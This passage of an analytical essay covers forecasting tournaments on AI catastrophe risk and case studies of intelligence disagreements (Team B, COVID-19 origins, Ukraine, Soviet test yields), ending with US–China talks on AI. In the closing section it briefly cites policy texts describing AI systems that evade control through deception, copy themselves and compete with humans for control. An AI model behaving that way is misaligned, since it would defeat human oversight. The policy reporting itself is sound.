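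This question changed both the period and the outcome, so it does not show how much each mattered. Results from the 2022 tournament suggest that the period matters more. Switching from extinction to catastrophe reduced the ratio between the groups' medians for 2100 only from about eight to six. In forecasts of extinction that assumed AGI would exist by 2070, extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 reduced the ratio from six to little more than two, because the AI experts' median rose from 6% to 7% while the superforecasters' rose from 1% to 3%.

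Many of the sceptics did not consider themselves relaxed about AI. One described a 1% risk as high, and another thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policies. Much of their disagreement with the concerned group was about how soon AI would take over, and neither group claimed to be confident about events so far in the future.

### Checking the short-range forecasts

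By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament, the institute compared these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

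| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Someone who had trusted both groups equally could now use Bayes' rule to decide whom to trust on AI progress. Each of the four results was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But the real ratio should be far smaller, because all four results have much the same cause: language models improved faster than people expected.

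Experts did not have the same advantage on other subjects. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups did worse than both a rule that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

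The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to believe, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the century as a whole. This is fairly weak evidence that no link exists, because many of the questions did little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. They were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. So far, neither side can cite its record as a reason for the other to defer to it.

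### The panel's forecasts in 2026

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. That is far less time than the participants in the 2023 study spent debating, but the survey can follow the same people over several years.

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked panelists in mid-2025 to rate the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. It repeated the question in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them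 roughly halved in nine months without any organised debate. New developments in AI are the obvious cause, but the institute had published the first round of answers, so some panelists may have moved towards figures they had read.

Superforecasters, once the more cautious group about AI progress, now give earlier dates than experts. Asked when an AI system would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a demanding definition that covers nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

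The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a major harm event as an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Panelists most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

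The survey also asked about a catastrophe caused by AI, defined as in the 2022 tournament. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If one expert were certain of slow progress and another of rapid progress, and both accepted these medians, their probabilities of catastrophe this century would differ by a factor of five. That is far smaller than the factor of more than 150 between the groups' probabilities at the end of the 2023 study.

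The panel's earlier answers do not give the chance of each scenario, so they cannot be used to weight the two rows and combine them into one estimate. According to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its wording on this point after criticism. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid, which is not the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

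The Forecasting Research Institute's written highlights give the catastrophe medians only for experts, so they don't show whether the superforecasters, who now expect faster progress than they did in 2022, have also become more worried about a catastrophe. The next survey, conducted in June and July 2026 and reported in the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits instead. Experts and superforecasters again gave similar answers to a near-term question. Both groups' median estimate of what a month's access to AI is worth to American users was about $450.

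### Why the groups stayed apart

Differences in definition explain much of the variation between surveys. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The panel's estimate was only 1% by 2030 under rapid progress, but its threshold for catastrophe was roughly 800 million deaths, while the survey's was a million. The survey also counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which the panel would class as only a major harm event. Definitions can't explain the gap between the two groups in the 2023 study, though, because both used the same one.

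The choice of participants probably explains part of that gap. The organisers recruited people who disagreed strongly, and they found the concerned group through organisations and a movement that already took AI risk seriously. A random pair of AI experts would probably have started closer together. Expert medians also vary with the sample. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while the larger panel's experts in 2026, using the same threshold, put it at 10% even assuming rapid progress.

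Choosing people with extreme views can also make their estimates appear to converge. If someone's estimate is extreme partly by accident, because of her mood or the last thing she read, she will tend to give a milder one when asked again. The small movements from 25% to 20% and from 0.10% to 0.12% are both in the direction this effect would produce.

Selection is a poorer explanation of why the gap stayed open, though it could explain this if the traits that led people into each group also made them hard to persuade. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. With eleven people in each group, this is only suggestive evidence. If temperament does affect the estimates, each participant faces Hanson's question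 of why her temperament should be a better guide to AI than her opponent's.

Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation of the 2022 results. They think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

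The first of these findings fits other explanations equally well. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable than humans should, without any bias, give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later decades. The second finding is harder to explain without bias, because four months of discussion should have taught people roughly what the others thought, and they had a reward for knowing it. But it concerns only the most worried participants, and the superforecasters also held to their estimates. The second finding also bears on Aumann's theorem, because people who misjudge each other's estimates do not have common knowledge of them.

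The lack of movement would also be unsurprising if the participants were Bayesians who began with different priors. The 2023 study gives some support to this explanation. As Lohn also noted, the sceptics reasoned from the usual slowness of change and the concerned group from the fate of less intelligent species. The superforecasters presumably knew what humans had done to large mammals, and the concerned participants knew that most predicted upheavals never happen. They disagreed about which history was relevant to AI, which no single fact could settle.

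The participants also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's account debated whether this was a general difference in outlook. One suspected the concerned participants of special pleading, unless they trusted such arguments on other subjects too. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. The first reader accepted this but answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them.

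That answer is partly a checkable claim about past arguments. The institute proposes studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. A clear result would show that some of what looks like a difference in priors is a difference in information. Most of the 2023 study's short-range questions will have answers in 2030, which may also show whether either group's methods work better over several years. The institute leaves open how much we should trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 were right.

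## Intelligence estimates before and after an exchange

The forecasters in the tournaments worked mostly from public evidence and had no reason to hide it. Intelligence analysts work from secret reports, often for governments with an interest in the answer. In the four cases below, analysts shared evidence, conclusions or both, with different results.

| Case | What the parties exchanged | What followed |
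|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear forces, 1976 | Outside analysts saw the data behind the official US estimate | The outsiders reached darker conclusions |
| Origin of COVID-19, from 2021 | US agencies had access to shared reporting | The agencies split |
| Russia's plans for Ukraine, 2021–22 | Washington gave warnings and some evidence to allies, and reportedly to China | Some allies doubted the warnings until Russia invaded |
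| Size of Soviet nuclear tests, 1974–90 | Scientists compared seismic evidence, then each side took measurements at the other's test site | Estimates converged, and both countries ratified the treaty |

### Team B and the Soviet Union

In the 1970s, US intelligence agencies regularly wrote a joint National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) reports that the board asked President Ford for a competing analysis in August 1975, and that the CIA's director, William Colby, resisted but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

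The board and the CIA set up three outside panels, which became known as Team B. Two studied technical questions, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. All three could examine the same data as the intelligence agencies' own analysts, so differences in information should have explained little of any disagreement that remained.

In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Pipes's panel mainly criticized the official estimates for *mirror-imaging*, which means assuming that Soviet leaders would think as American leaders would in their place. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed that the Soviet Union wanted its missiles mainly to deter an attack. The panel thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

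The two sides also disagreed about which evidence mattered. The panel complained that the official analysts relied on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources, and neglected "soft" evidence such as Soviet military doctrine. Their starting assumptions led to different answers on several narrower questions:

| Question | Official estimates | Pipes's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Soviet economy limit the build-up? | Yes, because civilian needs competed for resources | No, because the military had almost first claim on resources |
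| What was the new Backfire bomber for? | Mainly targets in Europe and China | Possibly the United States as well |
| Could the Soviet navy find American missile submarines in the open ocean? | Probably not within ten years | It might already have some new detection systems in use |

The Backfire dispute began over the bomber's range. Most agencies thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, while a CIA study estimated 1,850 to 2,100. The panel replied that the bomber could refuel in the air, so its use depended on what Soviet commanders intended. A better measurement of its range would not have settled that argument. The panel acknowledged that the Soviet air force had few tanker aircraft and seldom practised refuelling, but thought this could change quickly.

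The panel's reasoning about submarines was weaker. It saw a large Soviet research effort on ways of finding submarines without listening for them, but no finished system. It called the lack of one "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet navy might have deployed some systems unnoticed.

Under Bayes' rule, the failure to find a hidden system cannot count as evidence that one exists. Suppose the chance that such a system exists is 30%, and that American intelligence would detect it half the time if it existed and would never report one that did not exist. Finding nothing then lowers the chance to about 18%. If American intelligence were worse at detecting such systems, the chance would fall by less, but it could not rise. The panel could still argue that the scale of the research made a system likely, but its evidence would then be the research rather than the failure to find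 a system.

### What later evidence favoured

The panel was right that earlier estimates had often been too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* reports that estimates in the 1960s tended to understate Soviet missile deployments. But in the previous decade, the agencies had overstated them by about the same number of launchers. A constant habit of seeing the Soviet Union as a mirror image of the United States would not by itself explain errors in both directions.

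The panel was also partly right about Soviet military spending. In 1976, the agencies were already accepting evidence that the Soviet military budget for 1970 had been twice their estimate. The panel went further and predicted that civilian needs would not restrain Soviet nuclear forces in the foreseeable future. But in 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown more slowly since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

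The panel's weapons forecasts did worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the arms control scholar Anne Hessing Cahn later gave the number in service that year as 235. As the official estimate had predicted, no Soviet system able to track American missile submarines across the open ocean came to light in the following decade.

Soviet intentions are harder to judge, even with hindsight. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) traces how Team B's view of Soviet aims influenced later official estimates. Podvig argues from Soviet documents that Soviet missiles were less accurate than Washington believed and could not have given Moscow the advantage Americans feared. John Hines and his colleagues interviewed former Soviet officials and officers for a 1995 Pentagon study and concluded that American analysts had exaggerated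 Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly nuclear weapons deterred Soviet leaders. The interviewees may have wanted to appear more peaceful than they had been, but Podvig's evidence about the missiles doesn't depend on their testimony.

Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, judged that almost all of Team B's criticisms had turned out to be wrong, though he was not neutral, having worked on the official estimates. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a commentary in the agency's files, is more generous to Team B. It calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agrees that the agencies had put too little effort into understanding Russian thinking. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted extracts from Team B's report almost fifty years later, and its editors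 think some of the same faults still distort American assessments of rivals.

Both the panel and the official analysts could claim some support, though later evidence favoured the analysts on most of the specific forecasts. The panel's general advice, to study how an opponent actually thinks, could be sound even if its account of Soviet thinking was wrong.

### Why Team B's exchange changed so little

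The organisers had deliberately chosen people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat for Pipes's panel. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that this choice had determined the outcome in advance.

If so, the panel's conclusion was weak evidence about the Soviet Union. Suppose a panel chosen in this way would reach an alarming conclusion 95% of the time if the Soviet Union were seeking superiority, and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so a reader who started at 40% should move to about 44%. The panel's individual arguments might deserve much more weight than its conclusion, but the reader would have to examine them one by one.

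Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection in a separate statement. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. In 1962, a similar exercise might have used analysts who doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Senator Gary Hart thought the board had wanted to change the estimate's conclusions more than to improve its quality.

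On the technical questions, the committee found real give-and-take between the agencies' analysts and the outside panels, and thought the outsiders had contributed constructively. But the discussions of Soviet objectives produced little movement on the broader issues. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents, so even a change of mind might have reflected status as much as evidence.

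The committee declined to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. His objection was fair, but in 1978 the committee could not observe what Soviet leaders would do in a nuclear war. It could compare past forecasts with the number of missiles the Soviet Union had built, but that would not reveal why Soviet leaders had built them.

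### Confidence and probability in the COVID-19 assessments

The members of Pipes's panel came from outside the intelligence agencies, and the organisers had chosen them for their views. In the case of COVID-19, the agencies themselves split over the origin of the virus, though they had access to shared reporting. In May 2021, President Biden gave them 90 days to investigate whether the virus had first infected a person through contact with an animal or a laboratory accident.

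The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, published declassified assessments in 2021 and 2023. The CIA announced a change of position in January 2025. By then, the agencies had taken the following positions:

| Agency | More likely origin | Confidence | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Infected animal | Low | Same in 2021 |
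| FBI | Laboratory incident | Moderate | Same in 2021 |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory incident | Low, according to press reports | Undecided in 2021 |
| CIA | Research-related | Low | Undecided in 2021 and 2023 |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided in 2023 | None given | Undecided in 2021 |

The confidence levels in this table describe how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quality of the sources and how well they support each other, rather than how probable the judgement is. High confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means credible information that isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility.

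US intelligence agencies have a separate scale for probability. A directive on analytic standards defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. It tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a statement of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. The public statements on COVID-19 did combine them, for example by pairing "low confidence" with "most likely".

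Aumann's example of a coin with an unknown bias shows that two people can give the same probability when one has much better grounds for it. A person who considers every bias equally likely and has seen no tosses gives heads a probability of 1/2. So does a person who has seen 49 heads in 98 tosses. If the next toss is heads, the first person moves to 2/3, but the second moves only to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

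So an agency with "low confidence that a laboratory accident is more likely" still thinks an accident is more likely than not, and its estimate could be just above 50% or much higher. If the CIA thought the chance of a research-related origin was 55% and an agency on the other side thought it was 45%, their announcements would look opposed even though their estimates were only ten points apart. They could make the same announcements if their estimates were 80% and 20%. Since the agencies published no percentages, an outsider cannot tell how much they disagree.

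Aumann's theorem is about probabilities, so announcing a confidence level does not replace announcing an estimate. The confidence level can still help a listener decide how much weight to give the estimate.

### Shared reporting and a split verdict

The 2021 assessment attributed the split largely to how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both. Agencies with access to the same reporting can still disagree about how much weight to give a virus sample from a market compared with a report about a laboratory's safety practices. They may also start with different views of how often laboratories have accidents, or how often new viruses pass from animals to people.

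According to the 2023 assessment, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory incident for different reasons. If both reasons are good and independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the case for an accident is stronger than either agency's argument alone. But each agency could presumably read the other's analysis. If each had considered the other's main argument and found it unconvincing, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Counting agencies on each side is therefore a poor way to estimate the probability.

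When the CIA changed its estimate in 2025, it said both origins remained plausible, and press reports said that it had reassessed existing evidence instead of obtaining new intelligence. An ideal Bayesian would not change her estimate without new evidence, but real analysts can discover that they gave a report too much weight. The change may also have been small, since an agency can go from "undecided" to "more likely, with low confidence" by moving from 50% to 55%.

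Judgements outside the United States also differed. In March 2025, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80–95% in 2020. Three months later, the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens said that most of the available evidence supported transmission from animals. It did not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided information the group had requested. The missing information included genetic sequences from early patients, details of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of work and safety at the city's laboratories.

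American agencies cannot obtain those records through more discussion among themselves. Even with the records, the question might remain open if the first infection left no trace or if investigators doubted that the files were complete.

### Three kinds of doubt about Ukraine

The warnings about Ukraine had a much clearer outcome. From late 2021, American officials told allies that Russia was preparing a large invasion. The Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed NATO members in November, and the CIA's director, William Burns, went to Moscow to warn Russian officials of the consequences. The United States also published some of its findings. Britain broadly accepted the warning, but French and German officials were more sceptical, and Ukraine's government publicly played down the danger of a full-scale attack.

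Few people disputed that Russian forces were gathering near Ukraine. Commercial satellite photographs showed the build-up, and on 18 February 2022 the US ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe put the number of troops at 169,000 to 190,000. But a bluff works only if it looks like preparation for war, so most of the build-up was almost as likely if President Putin was bluffing as if he meant to attack.

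Other evidence distinguished better between an invasion and a bluff. In late January, Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved supplies of blood near the border. An analyst who had put the chance of invasion at 30%, and who thought this move was three times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff, should raise her estimate to about 56%. She should raise it less if she thought the report might be wrong, or that a careful bluffer would move blood too.

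Europeans doubted American intelligence partly because of the Iraq war. In 2003, the United States justified its invasion with claims about weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. The French security expert François Heisbourg told The Washington Post in 2022 that Europeans did not consider American intelligence naturally reliable. Washington also withheld details to protect its sources on Russian plans, so an ally that received only the conclusion had to decide how far to trust American analysts, as well as how likely a Russian invasion was.

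The third kind of doubt was about Moscow's intentions. Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had been right about the attack. French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. This argument was about what a sensible Russian leader would do, so an analyst could accept every satellite photograph and still believe it. It also resembled the mirror-imaging that Pipes's panel had complained about, because it assumed that Putin would see the costs as French analysts did.

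Russia invaded on 24 February, as American analysts had predicted, but they had shared some of Putin's optimism about the result. American officials had overestimated how quickly Russia could win, and Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. French analysts had correctly expected the war to take a heavy toll on Russia, but had wrongly inferred that Putin would therefore not start it.

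China's reaction is harder to interpret. The New York Times reported on 25 February 2022 that, over about three months, American officials had shown Chinese officials intelligence on the build-up and asked them to help prevent a war. The American officials said the Chinese had replied that they did not think an invasion was coming. The officials also said that Beijing had passed some of the information to Moscow and told the Russians that Washington was trying to sow discord.

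Chinese officials may have doubted the evidence, distrusted a rival with an obvious reason to divide China from Russia, or believed that Putin was bluffing. They may also have believed the warning and preferred not to say so. The newspaper relied on unnamed American officials, so an outsider has to judge their motives too. The statement that no invasion was coming is therefore weak evidence of how likely Chinese officials privately thought one was.

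### How a legal nuclear test could look illegal

In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking a limit on the size of nuclear tests. This dispute also involved secrecy and distrust, but the two sides came much closer to agreement.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, but the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect the limit. In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

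The evidence came mostly from earthquake recorders outside the Soviet Union. An explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, and seismologists convert the size of those waves into a magnitude. They use explosions of known yield to work out how magnitude corresponds to yield. Most of the known explosions American analysts used had taken place in Nevada.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, explains why this was a problem. Nevada lies in a geologically active region, and the hot rock deep beneath it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits seismic waves more strongly. An explosion there therefore produces a larger magnitude than an equal explosion in Nevada.

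The general relation is:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The logarithm is to base 10, and A and B depend on the type of wave. The bias correction is zero for Nevada and positive for a site where waves travel more easily. The constants that the US government used were classified. For the main Soviet site, seismologists later used explosions of announced yield to fit this relation:

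magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log(yield)

If the difference between the sites is 0.35 units of magnitude, a correction that scientists had used by 1988, the corresponding relation for Nevada is:

magnitude = 4.13 + 0.79 × log(yield)

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.2 on the first relation. An analyst who read 6.2 with the Nevada relation would get log(yield) = (6.2 − 4.13)/0.79, or about 2.62. That is a yield of roughly 420 kilotons, nearly three times the limit. Even partial corrections could make a legal test look suspicious:

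| Correction for the Soviet site | Yield inferred from a magnitude of 6.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 417 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 233 kilotons |
| 0.30 | 174 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 150 kilotons |

This resembles the earlier example in which governments A and B interpreted the same share of test warnings differently. The analysts could all agree that the magnitude was 6.2 and still disagree about whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. But here the disagreement depended on the properties of the rock, which they could investigate separately.

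### What changed before the joint experiment

Seismologists could study the rock beneath Nevada without Soviet permission. They measured the heat flowing out of the ground, the rock's electrical conductivity, and the speed of seismic waves through it, and all three measurements indicated unusually high temperatures.

They could also compare two kinds of wave from the same explosion. P waves travel through the deep, hot rock and lose energy there, while surface waves mostly bypass it. When explosions at the two sites produced equal surface waves, the P-wave magnitudes of the Soviet ones were larger by about 0.3 to 0.4, which indicated that the sites were not alike. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, panels of government-supported seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction during the decade before 1988, and the government raised it several times.

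Outsiders could do much of this work. As Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained in Physics Today, the United States had published enough of its own test yields for scientists to work out the Nevada relation accurately. A scientist without access to the government's secret formula could therefore construct one and see how much the Soviet results depended on it.

Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used P waves and a correction of 0.35 to estimate the yields of the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 152.7. The average fell to 149.7 when they included surface waves, which they had for two of the explosions.

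The scientists had chosen 0.35 to make the P waves consistent with the surface waves, so the closeness of those two averages was not independent confirmation. Measurements of heat and rock under Nevada also supported a correction, and they were stronger evidence.

An estimate above 150 kilotons also did not prove cheating, because even with the right correction, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons should give estimates above that figure. Official statements often described the seismic method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate in 95% of cases. With that accuracy, about one in five such tests would appear to exceed 200 kilotons. If the accuracy improved to a factor of 1.3, fewer than one in 60 would.

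Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, the office counted about 10 whose estimates could exceed the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the pattern as a whole and found it consistent with Soviet compliance. A senior official from the laboratory reported this finding to the Senate in February 1987, about two weeks before the administration repeated its charge.

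Critics of Soviet conduct also argued that the Soviet Union must have exceeded the treaty's limit, because its largest explosions in Kazakhstan had become noticeably bigger about two years after the treaty. This assumed that Soviet scientists had tested right up to the limit from the beginning, which seismographs could not show. Soviet tests there had shown a similar pattern before the treaty, and Moscow might have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

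### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test sites themselves. Its preferred method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushed and short-circuited the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how quickly its working length shrank. A larger explosion drives its shock wave outward faster, so scientists could calculate the yield if they knew the properties of the surrounding rock.

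The United States and the Soviet Union tried this at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists took measurements at an explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan on 14 September. These on-site measurements did not depend on how seismic waves travelled through thousands of kilometres of rock, so they gave an independent check on the seismic relation.

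In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated the yield of the September explosion from distant seismic records. They used relations derived before the experiment and obtained 113 kilotons, within the planned range of 100 to 150. An analyst using the uncorrected Nevada relation above would have estimated an explosion of that size at about 310 kilotons.

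Seismologists had known for years before the experiment that the Nevada formula was wrong for Kazakhstan, and they had already made most of the correction. The experiment gave both governments a measurement, taken with their own equipment, to check that correction against. Since a better correction also applies to old seismograms, they could use the result to re-examine past tests.

One explosion could calibrate only the surrounding area with similar rock, so the experiment left some uncertainty about other parts of the Soviet test sites. In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of some earlier explosions, which gave seismologists more data for the calibration. The two governments negotiated a new protocol that allowed measurements at test sites, and ratified the treaty in 1990.

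The Soviet offer to allow calibration was also informative. The Office of Technology Assessment noted the argument that a government that had been cheating would not have made the offer, because the results could expose its earlier tests. The offer was a more credible signal than a denial, which a cheating government could have issued without that risk.

### Why the yield estimates converged

A kiloton meant the same thing in Washington and Moscow, but Pipes's panel and the official estimators had no similar unit for Soviet ambition. An agency's "low confidence" could cover very different probabilities. Analysts could also trace most of the disagreement over test yields to one number, the bias correction, which geologists with no opinion about the Soviet government could then help estimate.

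They could also improve their methods with each new explosion. When American scientists combined three kinds of seismic measurement from Nevada tests, the uncertainty fell from a factor of 1.45 for the best single method to 1.33, because the random errors of the three methods were independent. Averaging could not remove an error common to all the measurements, such as a wrong correction for the rock, which is why the separate measurement at the test site was so useful.

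The origin of COVID-19 and the decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022 were one-off events. Analysts can compare them with earlier pandemics or crises, but they may disagree about which cases are relevant, and they cannot repeat the events to see whose method works better.

The difference is one of degree, because the other disputes were also partly measurable. Analysts could count Russian troops by satellite, and Pipes's panel eventually turned out to have expected too many Backfires. But agreeing on such facts did not settle the dispute about intentions, because each side could explain the same troops or bombers differently. Anyone who wants to use the yield dispute as a model for AI would need to find a question on which measurement would settle most of the disagreement.

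The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that whether a treaty is verifiable depends on how much risk of cheating is judged acceptable. People could therefore agree on the yield measurements and still disagree about whether the treaty was a good one. Two officials could agree that the uncertainty was a factor of 1.3, so that an estimate of 150 kilotons might mean a true yield anywhere from about 115 to 195. One might think a test of 195 kilotons would make no military difference, while the other might refuse to accept any undetected violation.

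## Exchanging assessments of AI danger between the United States and China

American and Soviet scientists could measure the explosions their governments disagreed about, but the United States and China have not yet agreed on anything to measure when assessing AI danger. Neither government seems to have published a probability of *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human control with no clear way to regain it, so there is no pair of figures to compare like government A's 20% and government B's 0.1%.

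### What each government has said

Both governments accept that the danger exists. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, they signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control" among the risks of advanced AI. But a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% could have signed it as readily as one that put it at 20%.

The American position has changed with the president. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered, among other things, models that might evade human control through deception. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was mainly about winning a technological race, though it also called for research on controlling AI systems and for testing advanced models for security risks.

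American politicians also disagree with each other, so it isn't obvious whose probability would count as the American one. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had earlier said talks with China could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

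China's most detailed statement on AI danger is version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards released in September 2025. It warns that future AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control, and it makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is non-binding guidance, and it doesn't estimate how likely the danger is. Chinese officials rarely argue about this in public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much they disagree.

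### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Each described its approach to the risks of AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

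Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

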